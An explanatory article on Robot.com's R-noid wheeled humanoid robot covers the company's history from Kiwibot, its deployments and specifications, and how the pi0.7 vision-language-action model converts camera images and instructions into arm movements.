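# Robot.com's R-noid, a wheeled humanoid robot that runs on Physical Intelligence's AI

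## The June 2026 launch and the company behind it

R-noid is a humanoid robot with two arms and a wheeled base instead of legs. Robot.com, a San Francisco company that for years ran campus delivery robots under the name Kiwibot, launched it on 22 June 2026. The company intends it for jobs in which a person handles similar objects all day, such as packing orders, picking goods in a warehouse, folding linen or helping in a restaurant kitchen. Physical Intelligence, a laboratory that develops AI models for robots, makes π0.7, the model that controls the arms. Customers pay for the robot's use and upkeep instead of buying it, under a contract called Robot-as-a-Service (RaaS).

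Nearly all the published figures on R-noid come from Robot.com or from interviews with its executives, mainly co-founder and chief executive Felipe Chavez Cortes.

### What Robot.com announced

In its press release, *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), the company divided the robot's work into five categories: Restaurant Assistant, Packer, Picker, Folder and Host. It named six target industries, which were industrial, logistics, healthcare, food services, lodging and "experiential", a marketing word for events and promotions. It said the five categories included 19 "deployable tasks" but did not list them. Judah Longgrear, the co-founder who runs the company's advertising business, repeated the number in a July interview, Pulse 2.0's *Robot.com*, but did not list the tasks either.

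Press reports give a few examples of the tasks. The Next Web's *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* mentions packaging orders, loading and unloading boxes, and preparing workstations. Hong, in *Robot.com expands commercial deployment of workplace humanoid robots in US*, adds guiding customers, which is presumably the Host's job. Without the full list, nobody outside the company can tell whether packing two kinds of lunch box counts as one task or two, so it is hard to judge the robot's versatility from the number 19.

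Robot.com chose these jobs because employers struggle to keep people in them. It cites staff turnover above 130 percent in quick-service restaurants and an average tenure of 1.2 years among warehouse pickers, but names no source for either figure. In Business Insider's *Robot.com CEO Wants to Automate the Work That Makes People Quit* (2026), Chavez offers the rule of thumb that if a person could do a job with two fingers, a robot very likely can too. Robot.com's aim is narrower than that of Figure AI and Tesla, which are building two-legged robots with five-fingered hands and must first solve the much harder problem of full dexterity.

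The June event was R-noid's commercial launch, but the company had already presented the robot in October 2025 as one of four robot types, according to Rocking Robots' *Robot.com Launches With 1.7 Million Real-World Robot Tasks Completed*. At the time, the company described it as a machine for kitchens and repetitive work. Chavez has said the move into humanoids took nearly two years.

### How the robot learns a job, and who supplies what

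π0.7 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Suppose the instruction is to put a sandwich in a paper bag. The cameras supply a picture of the counter, and from the picture and the sentence together the network computes how the arms and grippers should move. As the objects shift, new pictures come in and the network computes new movements. No programmer writes out the path of the arm for each sandwich. Robot.com's commercial argument rests on this: one model covers packing, picking and folding, so a new task should require more training and not a new machine.

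General models are trained on demonstration data, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, usually while a person steers it. Probably none of those recordings shows a particular customer's bags on that customer's counter. Robot.com therefore visits the site, chooses the tasks to automate and collects hours of robot data. It uses the data for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data from one task, robot or site. Chavez said some tasks need 50 hours of data, and the company says the whole process takes eight to twelve weeks.

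Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot, on site or remotely. Before the robot starts work, a person can steer it to produce the demonstrations. Afterwards, a person can take over when the robot gets stuck, and The Next Web reports that such remote support remains a key part of how Robot.com deploys R-noid. Chavez expects about 70 percent autonomy in the first rollouts, though the published accounts don't make clear whether this is a share of working time or of completed tasks. A customer therefore pays for some human labour as well as the robot.

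Several other companies contribute to the product, including Physical Intelligence, which provides the model for the arms. It is not entirely clear which version the robots use. The launch release mentions only π0.7, while Chavez has said that the two companies have been developing custom models together since 2025. Both statements could be true if the custom models are fine-tuned versions of π0.7, but Robot.com has not said whether they are.

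Robot.com wrote that it "is working with" FieldAI, a developer of autonomy software, to bring R-noid models for moving safely through busy spaces and coordinating several robots. It is unclear whether the robots already at customers' sites in June used these models. Nvidia supplies the Jetson computer modules that run perception, planning and control on board, and the Isaac Sim software in which Robot.com tests its robots before they reach a customer. Formic, the deployment partner, helps customers run pilots, install the robots and expand their use.

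Yukai Engineering, a Japanese studio that makes expressive consumer robots, advised on materials, manufacturing and interaction design. The collaboration produced R-soul, the software R-noid uses to signal its intentions and status and to show some personality. Chavez told the newsletter storylayer, in *A Fire, a Vigil, and Believing Objects Have Spirits*, that he would rather hand this work to specialists than spend years catching up with them.

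Robot.com thanks Astribot for its support but does not disclose the company's role or say anything else about it. According to Humanoid.Guide, Lai Jie founded Astribot, formally named Stardust Intelligence, in Shenzhen in December 2022, and the company sells its own humanoids. The obvious guess is that it supplied hardware, but this is unconfirmed.

### From Kiwibot to Robot.com

Before he built robots, Chavez ran a grocery-delivery company in his native Colombia and sometimes made the deliveries himself, which he found exhausting and dull. In 2017 he started Kiwibot with David Rodriguez and Sergio Pachon Reyes in response to the price of food delivery in Berkeley. The company ran its first pilot on the University of California campus there.

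The company's early years gave it a taste for robots with character, which later led to R-soul. Chavez added eyes to the machines after watching drunken students mistreat a prototype, because he thought people would be ashamed to be seen kicking something that looked like an animal. In December 2018 one of the robots caught fire on campus because an employee had fitted a defective battery. Chavez pulled the whole fleet off the pavements for inspection and, he told storylayer, thought his career in robotics was over. Hundreds of students then held a candlelit vigil for the burnt robot.

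Kiwibot made more than 150,000 deliveries at Berkeley before it expanded to other cities, according to *Kiwibots Officially Launch at Westchester Campus*, a notice from Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles. In 2021 the company began working with Sodexo, a French food-service group that runs dining halls on many American campuses. The first three universities in the partnership were Gonzaga, New Mexico State and Loyola Marymount, which took ten robots. Students at Loyola Marymount paid two dollars per delivery plus 10 percent of the order.

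Sodexo also became an investor. In February 2022, when Kiwibot had 200 robots on ten campuses, Sodexo (2022) announced that the fleet would grow to more than 1,200 robots on 50 campuses by the end of that year. Nearly three years after that deadline, the company reported "more than 500" robots across all its customers. This shortfall is a reason for caution about Robot.com's predictions of how fast it can deploy humanoids.

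Two changes then made the company less of a delivery business. In 2024 it acquired Nickelytics, an advertising-technology firm that Longgrear had co-founded, and began selling advertising space on its robots. In October 2025 it relaunched as Robot.com, a name it had already been using alongside the old one. Longgrear says "Kiwibot" suited a single robot better than a range of five products.

Robot.com's delivery work led it to develop a robot with arms. As orders grew, restaurant staff had to walk outside and put the containers into the waiting robots. Customers had to retrain workers or even hire extra people to do this, Chavez told Business Insider. With the trip automated, loading was the next bottleneck, and the company started to think about a machine that could grasp things. Longgrear likewise says that Robot.com did not set out to build a humanoid.

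### What the company's totals count

Robot.com opens nearly every announcement with its cumulative totals for tasks and robots. When it changed its name, it claimed more than 1.7 million tasks and more than 500 robots in *Robot.com Launches With 1.7 Million Real-World Robot Tasks Completed*. At the R-noid launch eight months later, it claimed over 2.5 million tasks and still more than 500 robots. The robot count has hardly changed since mid-2025, when the company already claimed over 500 in *Golf Course Food Service Gets a Robot Upgrade*.

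The growth in tasks is believable. An extra 800,000 in just under eight months is about 3,400 a day, or roughly seven a day for each of 500 robots. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that 125 robots from the rival company Avride typically make 1,500 deliveries a day at Ohio State University, which is twelve per robot while classes are in session. An average of seven is plausible for Robot.com, since the period includes holidays and some of its robots do other work. However, Robot.com does not define a "task" in these releases, and both totals are rounded.

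Most of this activity comes from delivery robots, which made up around 400 of the company's 500-odd robots in June 2026, by Chavez's count. Wessling and Demaitre (2026), in *Robot.com partners with Sodexo to roll out more sidewalk delivery robots*, give a higher figure of more than 500 for the delivery model alone, called R-Kiwi. They may be counting every unit ever deployed, though they do not say so. They also credit R-Kiwi with 2.4 million completed tasks. The company total is just over 2.5 million, which leaves roughly 100,000 for the cargo robots, the advertising robots and R-noid combined. These totals are evidence that Robot.com can keep a large fleet running, including remote monitoring and repairs, but not that R-noid can pack a box.

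### Where R-noid is at work

Robot.com had deployed fewer than 40 R-noids at about a dozen customers by the time of the launch. The company repeated this figure on its website a week beforehand, in *Robot.com's CEO on automating the work that makes people quit* (2026), and placed the customers in industrial, food-service and logistics settings. The launch release, however, describes the five job categories as "deployed across six industry verticals". The other three, healthcare, lodging and events, were most likely markets Robot.com hoped to enter, since it named no site in any of them.

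Chavez said that month that the company had "20 or so" customers in total. If both of his numbers are right, more than half of those customers had R-noids, about three each on average. Only two of these deployments have been described publicly.

One site is the Harbor Links golf course in North Hempstead, New York, where an R-noid loads food into delivery robots and helps the staff pack orders. It is almost certainly the unnamed "award-winning golf course" where Robot.com's launch release says the Packer is live. Harbor Links was already a customer. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Harbor Links enlists Kiwibot* traces the project to 2024, when Kelley Brooke of Brooke Management Group worked with the company to adapt campus delivery robots to carry food and drinks to golfers. Those robots created the job of loading them, which R-noid now does. Harbor Links is a natural first site because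 Robot.com already knew the premises and controls the delivery robots that R-noid loads. For the same reason, it is a weak guide to how R-noid would perform at a new customer's site.

The other is a "major food manufacturing facility" that Robot.com does not name. The Packer was not yet part of normal production there in June. Robot.com said it was "moving toward production" and called the "early results" validating, but did not publish them.

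It is unclear whether the dozen customers have signed paid contracts or are running pilots. The Next Web calls the robots "commercially deployed", and Longgrear has said that the company's robots in general work for paying customers. But Robot.com's own term is "lighthouse deployments", which in business means early showcase installations, often on special terms. None of these accounts gives the price, length or minimum volume of any R-noid contract, or quotes an R-noid customer on the results. Some of the dozen may well be paying in full, but the public record doesn't show which.

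### Developments after the launch

In the months after June, most of Robot.com's news was about its other machines. On 2 July it announced a partnership that would take its advertising robots to Asia for the first time (*Robot.com Named Official Robotics Partner of LEAP East*, 2026). In August it presented R-Dog, a four-legged robot for deliveries and advertising that can climb stairs. In *Meet R-Dog, the Robot Dog That Climbs Stairs With Packages*, Ticong (2026) describes it as a concept planned for commercial use in 2027.

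The largest deal of the summer, announced on 20 August, was an agreement with Sodexo covering campus delivery and robot advertising. In *Robot.com and Sodexo Sign Seven-Year Agreement to Expand Partnership* (2026), the company calls it its largest single enterprise deployment. The release mentions R-noid only in the standard company description at the end, although Sodexo runs many kitchens and, according to Chavez, cannot fill its open positions. The timing suited Robot.com's delivery business. In May, Starship Technologies, the pioneer of campus delivery with robots on 67 campuses, had announced that it was turning to groceries, partly because its campus robots had only about seven months of work a year.

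In early September, Chavez told Wessling and Demaitre that some companies that would make excellent customers for humanoids are not ready for them or are still sceptical, so they begin with delivery or advertising robots and the relationship grows from there. He also said the company's robots had worked a quarter of a million revenue-generating hours in the first half of 2026, and that the goal is a million a year. Spread over 500 robots, the first-half total is a little under three hours a day each. He did not say how many of those hours were R-noid's or update the June count of fewer than 40.

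A new US rule may affect how quickly that count can rise. On 28 July the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-produced mobile robots, including humanoids, to its Covered List of equipment it treats as a security risk. Quartz (2026) reported that the restriction applies to new models and does not apply to robots that customers already own or that the agency has already authorised. An executive at Starship told Axios that the new sourcing rules were a problem for every robot provider and could make the business unprofitable. The effect on R-noid depends on where Robot.com has it built and whether the current model was already authorised in July. The company's launch release covers neither point.

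## The robot's body, sensors and navigation

R-noid is 1.7 m tall and weighs 90 kg. Its two arms are 0.82 m long and sit on a jointed torso, above a base 0.55 m across. Robot.com's product page, *R-noid*, lists a working height from the floor to 1.9 m and a payload of 4 kg per arm. These are the manufacturer's ratings, and there are no independent measurements of them.

### Joints and reach

A degree of freedom (DoF) is one independent way a joint or mechanism can move. A door hinge has one. Excluding the grippers, R-noid's upper body has 20: seven in each arm, four in the torso and two in the neck. The base adds three more because it can roll forwards, slide sideways and rotate.

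Six joints are in principle enough for an arm to place a gripper exactly, because the placement is defined by six numbers, three for the gripper's position and three for the way it points. But a six-joint arm can usually reach a given placement in only a handful of postures, and if the elbow hits a shelf in all of them, the arm cannot do the job. A seventh joint adds a spare degree of freedom, so the elbow can swing through an arc while the gripper stays still, much as a person can raise and lower an elbow with their palm pressed flat on a table. When a robot reaches into a deep carton or between two racks, that spare movement often determines whether the arm fits. The drawbacks are that the arm must carry an extra motor and the software must choose among infinitely many postures, some of which get in the way of the next movement.

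Robot.com has not explained what each of the four torso joints does, but they may work like those of the Galaxea R1, a research robot with a similar layout. According to *BEHAVIOR Robot Suite* (2025), two of the R1's torso joints turn the waist and bend the hips, and the other two work like knees. This kind of torso lets a robot squat to pick something off the floor. It can also help an arm reach around an obstacle, which is useful on the R1 because each arm has only six joints. However, moving the torso to help one arm also moves the other, which is awkward if that hand is holding a bag open.

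### What the arms can lift

The strain on an arm depends on how far out it holds the load. A 4 kg object at the end of a horizontal 0.82 m arm puts a torque of 4 × 9.81 × 0.82, or about 32 newton-metres, on the shoulder, not counting the arm's own weight. At half the distance, the torque is half as large, so some manufacturers publish more than one lifting limit. Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications* gives the arm on its Spot robot a maximum lift of 11 kg, but a continuous lift of 5 kg when extended half a metre. Robot.com gives only the 4 kg figure, without saying at what distance it applies or whether it includes the gripper. R-noid takes interchangeable grippers, so a heavy one might use up part of the allowance.

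If the stated 4 kg limit is accurate, one arm can lift nearly any single item in a takeaway order. A bag with a sandwich, a side dish and a drink weighs less than 1 kg. A US gallon of milk, at about 3.9 kg, is right at the limit for one arm. A twelve-pack of soft-drink cans weighs around 4.5 kg and needs both arms, while a case of 24 exceeds their combined limit of 8 kg.

That combined figure is optimistic for boxes. If the contents have slid to one side, one arm carries more than half the weight, and an arm that holds a box by pressing on its sides uses some of its strength to squeeze. Published experiments with similar robots tend to use lighter loads. The Chinese company Astribot rates its S1 humanoid at 5 kg per arm, but *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (Astribot Team, 2025) describes a bag of cat food weighing about 2 kg, which the robot lifted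 with both arms, as a high payload.

The lifting limit affects moving a full case more than filling one. The packing jobs on Robot.com's product page include putting tortillas into cases from a turntable, placing plastic parts and assembling cardboard boxes, all of which involve handling small pieces. R-noid can easily load twelve 1 kg packets one by one, but it cannot lift the full case, so a conveyor or a person has to take it away.

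### A three-hour battery and an eight-hour shift

R-noid runs for three hours on its battery. Robot.com also lists plug-in support and a 110-volt supply, so the robot can presumably work while plugged in. Battery life would then hardly matter at a packing table or folding station, but the cable would limit how far the base can move, and people could trip over it.

For a robot that has to move around, such as a Picker or a Host, the result depends on the charging time, which Robot.com has not published. Let *c* be the hours a full recharge takes and *w* the hours of work in an eight-hour shift. If the robot starts full and ends empty, then

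*w*/3 = 1 + (8 − *w*)/*c*

The left side is the number of charges the robot uses, and the right side is the charge it started with plus what it gains while parked. A two-hour recharge gives six hours of work, and a one-hour recharge gives six and three-quarters. Over consecutive shifts, the robot doesn't start each one fully charged, so the share of time it can work falls to 3/(3 + *c*). With a two-hour recharge, that is 60 percent, or 4.8 hours in every eight. Robot.com markets R-noid for multi-shift work, but a customer who wants a mobile robot around the clock would need spare robots or batteries that staff can swap quickly. The published specifications don't list swappable batteries.

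### Wheels against legs

R-noid's base is holonomic, which means it can move in any direction without turning first. A car has to drive forwards and back to get half a metre to the left, but a holonomic robot at a counter can slide sideways with its arms still facing the work. R-noid's top speed of 2 m/s, about 7 km/h, is faster than a brisk walk, though it would have to go slower near people.

According to The Next Web, choosing wheels means the robot can't climb stairs but is more stable, costs less and is quicker to bring to market. A wheeled robot spends no energy on balancing as long as its centre of mass stays above the area between its wheels. If someone presses the emergency stop, it stays upright, whereas a two-legged robot that loses power usually falls over. A fall by a 90 kg machine is dangerous in a narrow kitchen. Leaving out legs also removes many powerful motors and the software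 that coordinates them.

A tall robot on wheels can still tip over. Suppose R-noid holds 4 kg in each hand, 0.82 m in front of its centre. The load shifts the combined centre of mass forwards by 8 × 0.82/98, or nearly 7 cm. If the wheels are at the edges of the base, the centre of mass can move about 27 cm before the robot tips, so the load uses a quarter of that margin before the robot leans, brakes or meets a bump. The Astribot Team's control software for the S1 limits where the robot's centre of mass may go to prevent tipping. R-noid needs a similar limit, but Robot.com has not described one.

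Wheeled bases can usually handle small obstacles. *TidyBot++* (2024) presents an open-source holonomic base that crosses door thresholds, floor mats and lift gaps, and copes with thick carpet. R-noid's base is a different design, and Robot.com gives no maximum step or slope for it, so a buyer with floor drains or a ramp at the loading dock should ask for those limits.

One argument for legs is that many city restaurants keep their stock in a basement, and a robot that can't use stairs needs a person to fetch the next box of cups. A legged robot can also step over a hose or a pallet that would stop a wheeled one. Construction companies already rely on this ability. McLaren Construction, for example, says it is deploying autonomous robots that handle stairs, doors and other obstacles. Legged robots are also improving quickly. In *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* (Taylor,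 2026), the computer scientist Peter Bentley credits training in simulation for robots that move more fluidly and recover when they stumble. The article also describes a humanoid that beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record by two tenths of a second at a competition in China, then ran into the padded wall at the end of the track because nobody had programmed it to stop.

Robot.com has chosen legs for routes that require them. Its R-Dog prototype has wheels built into its feet, according to Yanko Design's *Meet the Robot Dog Built to Climb Your Stairs With Your Packages*. The Swiss company RIVR also combines legs and wheels in a delivery robot that already carries restaurant orders in Zürich. New Mobility News' *This robot dog ‘poops’ your parcel, while selling you ads* (2026) reports that the robot rolls for efficiency and uses its legs for kerbs and stairs.

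Wheels suit R-noid's present jobs better than legs. A robot that packs orders spends most of the shift within a few steps of one table, and a workplace that moves goods on trolleys already has flat floors where the robot needs to travel. The case for wheels is weaker if Robot.com wants one robot to do a whole job, including the trip to the storeroom.

### What each sensor detects

R-noid has colour-and-depth (RGB-D) cameras in the head, on the chest and on both wrists. These record a colour image and the distance to each point in it, so the software can tell a box from a picture of a box. The head camera gives the overview. On the S1, which has cameras in the same places, the chest camera covers the middle distance and the wrist cameras give close views during fine work. The wrist views are important because a robot's arm often blocks the view from its head as the gripper closes. Robot.com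 lists rates of up to 120 images per second for the head and chest cameras, and a resolution of up to 1600 by 1200 pixels, though probably not both at once.

The base uses LiDAR, which sends out laser light and measures how long the reflections take to return. Scanners at the front and rear together cover all 360 degrees around the robot. The software uses their measurements to build a map and locate walls, tables and people's legs. LiDAR works in the dark but can miss clear glass because the light passes through it.

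Eight ultrasonic sensors fill some of that gap. They emit sound too high for people to hear and time the echo, which comes back from a glass door as well as from a wall. They give only a rough indication of an object's direction or shape, and soft cloth can absorb the echo, so they serve mainly as a short-range warning.

The list contains no touch or force sensors, which would measure how hard a robot is pressing on a sandwich. These may not be essential, since the Astribot Team estimates contact forces on the S1 from motor signals and a mathematical model of the body, without dedicated sensors. It is unknown whether R-noid does the same.

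R-noid has an AMD Ryzen 5 processor for the base and an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin module for AI. That alone does not show whether the Jetson also runs the full π0.7 model.

### FieldAI's navigation layer

FieldAI's software is meant to get R-noid from place to place safely. A learned navigation model can make confident mistakes, such as treating a dark stairwell as floor. The launch release, *Robot.com Launches R-noid*, calls such errors hallucinations and says FieldAI's models prevent them by building in physics.

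FieldAI's *Field Foundation Models* describes the method in general terms. The software maintains a "Belief World Model", an estimate of the surroundings that includes how uncertain each part is. If the software cannot determine whether something ahead is an obstacle, the robot slows down, takes another route or gathers more information. FieldAI says the system needs no map in advance and no connection to outside computers. Working without a map would be useful in a restaurant, where chairs are often moved.

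FieldAI divides its software into three layers. Dynamics Foundation Models handle balance, movement and manipulation for a particular robot body, Field Foundation Models plan whole missions and account for their risks, and Multiagent Foundation Models share work among several robots. R-noid's arm skills, however, come from Physical Intelligence. When the robot needs to slide 10 cm to the left to reach a box, either company's model could plausibly command that movement. Robot.com has not published how the two divide control, or which one prevails if π0.7 commands a movement that FieldAI's software rates as unsafe.

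FieldAI's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of site. FieldAI's *Field-Deployed General Robot Intelligence* claims thousands of missions at hundreds of sites on three continents, and its 2026 press releases mainly concern construction and heavy industry. FieldAI (2025) has also published a case study with the builder DPR. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged Spot robots that FieldAI uses, reports that customers cut inspection and documentation time by more than 90 percent compared with manual work. Both companies profit from these sales, and the 90 percent figure does not measure how often a robot bumped into something or needed rescuing.

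The founders' record in competitions is stronger evidence. Contrary Research, which analyses private companies for investors, reports that a team including FieldAI's founders Agha and Fan won the 2020 urban round of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team coordinated 11 walking, rolling and flying robots without human control. In 2022 the founders' group became the first in a second DARPA programme to complete all eight off-road courses at the first attempt. These results show that the founders can build navigation software for hard terrain. However, that software was a predecessor of today's models, and a lunch rush is difficult for other reasons, mainly that people change direction without warning.

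*Risk-Guided Diffusion* (2025), an independent study of the same problem, reports that adding risk awareness to learned navigation models made them safer but brought only modest gains over a basic safety filter. It attributes the modest gains to the models' short memory and the limited variety of paths they propose. FieldAI's design may well do better, but showing that would require collision and intervention rates from busy indoor sites.

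### R-soul and the people nearby

People working next to a robot need to know what it will do next. A cook who reaches across the counter as the arm swings round can get hurt, even if the robot planned its movement perfectly. R-soul signals through a front display, LED lights and a voice. A microphone and speaker let R-noid hold conversations, which the Host must do to guide visitors.

Robot.com says more about the robot's charm than about its warning signals. On its product page, the company promises emotions, personality and "meaningful conversations", and offers caps, clothing and advertising displays in the customer's brand. The page has no explanation of which light or expression means that an arm is about to move or that the robot is stuck. The company also hasn't published a test of whether bystanders understand the signals. A friendly appearance can also backfire if it leads people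 to stand too close or overestimate the robot's awareness.

### The earlier R-noid

The robot that went on sale in June 2026 differs from earlier descriptions under the same name. Humanoid.Guide's *RNoid* describes a friendly front-desk robot that is 160 cm tall and weighs 50 kg, with five-fingered hands and a six-hour battery. If those figures are right, the current machine weighs nearly twice as much and runs for half as long. But Humanoid.Guide marks the entry as unverified, and the 9 kg it lists for the robot's strength looks like a mix-up of units. An older company page, *R-top*, gives a payload of 9 pounds per arm, almost exactly today's 4 kg.

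The reception role may come from the directory more than from Robot.com. The *R-top* page described R-noid as a robot for factory floors and logistics lines, and R-top, a version for fixed surfaces, as one for precise or delicate tasks. It listed six degrees of freedom for the arms, one fewer than now. Another unverified directory entry, There's AI For That's *RNoid*, lists seven, along with a payload of 11 pounds (5 kg) and a release date of January 2026. Robot.com therefore seems to have changed the arms, and perhaps the whole body, in the months before the launch.

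### Is R-noid based on the Astribot S1?

Astribot's role in R-noid is undisclosed, but R-noid's specifications are very close to the S1's. The S1 figures below come from the Astribot Team's paper and Astribot's data sheet.

| | R-noid | Astribot S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.7 m | 1.7 m |
| Weight | 90 kg | 90 kg |
| Joints in each arm | 7 | 7 |
| Joints in torso and head | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Base | Holonomic | Holonomic |
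| Vertical reach | 0 to 1.9 m | 0 to 2 m |
| Payload per arm | 4 kg | 5 kg |
| Top speed | 2 m/s | 2 m/s in the paper, 1.67 m/s as sold (can be unlocked) |
| Depth cameras | Head, chest, both wrists | Head, chest, both wrists |
| LiDAR | Front and rear | One in the paper, two on the data sheet |
| Ultrasonic sensors | 8 | None listed |
| Battery | 3 hours | 1,000 Wh |

The shared layout is no proof of origin, since the Galaxea R1 also has a four-joint torso and an omnidirectional base. The matching weight is stronger evidence, because weight depends on hundreds of separate design decisions. The RB-Y1, a comparable wheeled humanoid from Rainbow Robotics, is 30 cm shorter than R-noid but weighs 131 kg. Two independent designs would be unlikely to agree on height, weight, speed and every joint count.

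Building on the S1 would also be normal. RBTX's *Astribot* describes the robot as sold with programming interfaces, simulation tools and virtual-reality teleoperation so that others can develop for it. The 5 kg payload in the January listing also matches the S1. However, R-noid has a lower payload and slightly less reach than the S1, and its ultrasonic sensors are not listed for the S1. Heavier grippers, a more cautious rating and added equipment could explain these differences, but so could a separate design.

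A shared origin is the simplest explanation, though no published source confirms it. One distinctive feature of the S1 is that cables, which work somewhat like tendons, help move its joints. Knowing whether R-noid's arms also use cables could help settle the question, but Robot.com has not revealed how they work. If the body is made in China, future models could come under the FCC's July restrictions.

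### Safety and hygiene standards

Robot.com has not published any safety certification or food-hygiene rating for R-noid, though it may have them. By contrast, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Academia Kit* (2023) lists ISO 13850 for the emergency stop and IEC 60825-1 for laser eye safety. Both standards are relevant to R-noid, which also needs a stop button and carries LiDAR.

Several other standards apply, depending on the workplace. ISO 10218 is the main one for industrial robots, and its American counterpart is ANSI/A3 R15.06. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers robots that share a space with people and limits how hard they may press or strike different parts of the body. ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including wheeled bases with arms. ISO 13482 and UL 3300, which cover service robots, better fit a Host in a hotel lobby.

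Even if the robot were certified, whoever installs it would still have to assess the task, gripper and surroundings at each site, because the same arm is far more dangerous holding a knife than a paper cup.

Working in a kitchen also brings hygiene requirements. The American food equipment standards NSF/ANSI 2 and NSF/ANSI 169 require suitable materials and surfaces that staff can clean properly. They matter most where the robot touches unwrapped food or works right beside it. Crumbs and grease can collect in an arm's many joints, and R-soul's optional clothing would also need washing.

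The current R-noid's protection against water is just as unclear, because Robot.com has published no rating for it. Humanoid.Guide lists the earlier version as IP32, which means it is protected against dripping water but not a hose. If the current model is no better, staff in a food factory would have to move or cover it before washing down the line.

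## How the π0.7 model turns images and instructions into arm movements

π0.7 belongs to a family of models that began with Google's RT-2 in July 2023. To make RT-2, Google trained a language model that also handles images to output robot actions directly, as Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains. Physical Intelligence published π0.7 on 16 April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it works on the laboratory's own robots. Robot.com has not published the settings it uses on R-noid, so any example with R-noid has to assume that they follow the paper.

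### From camera to motor

Suppose R-noid is told to "put the sandwich in the bag". The model takes up to four camera images at a time, one from the front, one from each wrist and optionally one from the rear. Software shrinks each image to 448 by 448 pixels before the model receives it. Each camera can also supply up to six earlier frames, spaced one second apart. These help when the robot's arm hides the sandwich, because they still show where it was.

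An encoder with 400 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training) turns the images into tokens. A token is a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes as one unit, much as a language model processes a word. The encoder compresses a camera's whole history into as many tokens as a single image would need, so the memory doesn't increase the number of tokens the larger network has to process.

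That larger network is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, including the encoder. Physical Intelligence started from Gemma 3, an open Google model already trained on pictures and text, so π0.7 needs robot recordings to learn how to handle a sandwich but not what one looks like. The network also receives the robot's joint positions, because the same picture can require different movements depending on where the elbow is.

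A second, smaller network, the action expert, has 860 million parameters. It uses the larger network's internal results to compute an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the model predicts together. A chunk has 50 steps, each with a target for every joint and gripper. The action expert has to run several times for each chunk, which is a good reason to keep it small.

Finally, a simple controller turns the targets into motor effort. For each joint it computes

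effort = *K*p × (target angle − actual angle) − *K*d × joint speed

where *K*p and *K*d are fixed settings. The first term pulls the joint towards its target, harder the further away it is. The second acts as a brake, so that the arm doesn't overshoot and swing back. As the gripper closes on the sandwich, the cameras supply new images and the cycle starts again.

### What training optimises

During training, the model gets the images and joint positions from a moment in a recording, and has to assign a high probability to the movements that actually followed. Ai and colleagues write the objective as

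max over θ of E[ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's parameters, about 5 billion in all |
| π_θ | The probability that the model assigns with those parameters |
| t | The present time step |
| H | The length of the chunk, 50 steps |
| a_{t:t+H} | The recorded movements from now to the end of the chunk |
| T | How far back the model's memory reaches |
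| o_{t−T:t} | The recent camera images and joint positions |
| C_t | The context, or prompt, which includes the instruction |
| E | The average over the training recordings |

The logarithm penalises confident errors heavily. The score is −0.69 if the model gives the recorded movement a probability of 0.5, and −4.6 if it gives 0.01. Training adjusts θ in small steps to raise the average score. The probabilities above are only illustrative, because the action expert's training method maximises an approximate lower bound on the score and does not compute it exactly.

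Physical Intelligence trains the vision-language model to predict movements encoded as discrete symbols, much as a language model learns to predict words. It trains the action expert to output continuous joint targets. The action expert can use everything the larger vision-language model computes, but its training errors do not alter that model. Ai and colleagues chose this arrangement because learning from discrete symbols is comparatively stable.

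### Turning noise into a movement

The action expert uses a technique called flow matching. A network trained instead to output one movement, with a penalty for its squared distance from the recorded one, fails when people do the same task in different ways. For example, if a cup stands between the gripper and the sandwich, the operator might pass 10 cm to the left of the cup in half the recordings and 10 cm to the right in the other half. The path with the smallest average squared error runs down the middle, into the cup.

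Flow matching starts from random numbers and shifts them gradually until they form a movement. To make a training example, the software takes a recorded movement and some random noise, and blends them:

blend = (1 − *s*) × noise + *s* × movement

Here *s* runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the finished movement. The network receives the blend, *s*, the images and the prompt, and must predict the direction from the noise to the movement, which is movement − noise. When the robot is operating, its software starts with fresh noise, and the network computes a direction. The software moves the numbers a fifth of the way along that direction and repeats the process, for a total of five steps per chunk in π0.7.

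A simplified example shows how this avoids the cup. The movement is a single number, the distance by which the gripper passes to the right of the cup, and the recordings contain only +10 cm and −10 cm. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the network is assumed to have learned perfectly. If the random starting point is +5 cm, the five steps take it to 4.0, 3.3, 3.4, 6.0 and finally 10 cm. The number first moves towards zero because a blend that is mostly noise could have come from either kind of recording. By the third step it fits the +10 cm recordings better, and the last two steps take it the rest of the way. A start at −5 cm goes through the same values with the signs reversed and ends at −10 cm.

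A real chunk contains many more numbers. Two six-joint arms, each with a gripper, need 14 targets per step, or 700 over 50 steps. The action expert refines all of them together so that the movement is consistent from start to finish and the two arms are coordinated.

A model that uses flow matching to reproduce its recordings faithfully also reproduces the bad ones. If operators dropped the sandwich in a tenth of the recordings, the robot would drop it about a tenth of the time. Real networks also separate strategies less cleanly than the ideal network in the calculation, and Ai and colleagues warn that naive training on very mixed data still averages across strategies and gives poor results. Physical Intelligence labels the recordings to address these problems.

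### Labels that make bad recordings useful

Physical Intelligence's earlier models received a short description of the task. π0.7 can also receive information on how to do it. For the sandwich, a full prompt might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Example | Source while the robot works |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put the sandwich in the bag | The user |
| Subtask | Pick up the sandwich | A second model or a person |
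| Speed | 500 steps | Set for each task from recorded lengths |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | False | Always false |
| Control mode | Joint | Chosen for the task |
| Subgoal images | The gripper holding the sandwich | An image-generating model (optional) |

The second model in the table is a high-level policy that splits a long job into subtasks. A person can do this instead by giving the robot spoken instructions one step at a time, and Physical Intelligence can later train the high-level policy on those instructions. The control mode sets whether π0.7 outputs joint angles or gripper positions.

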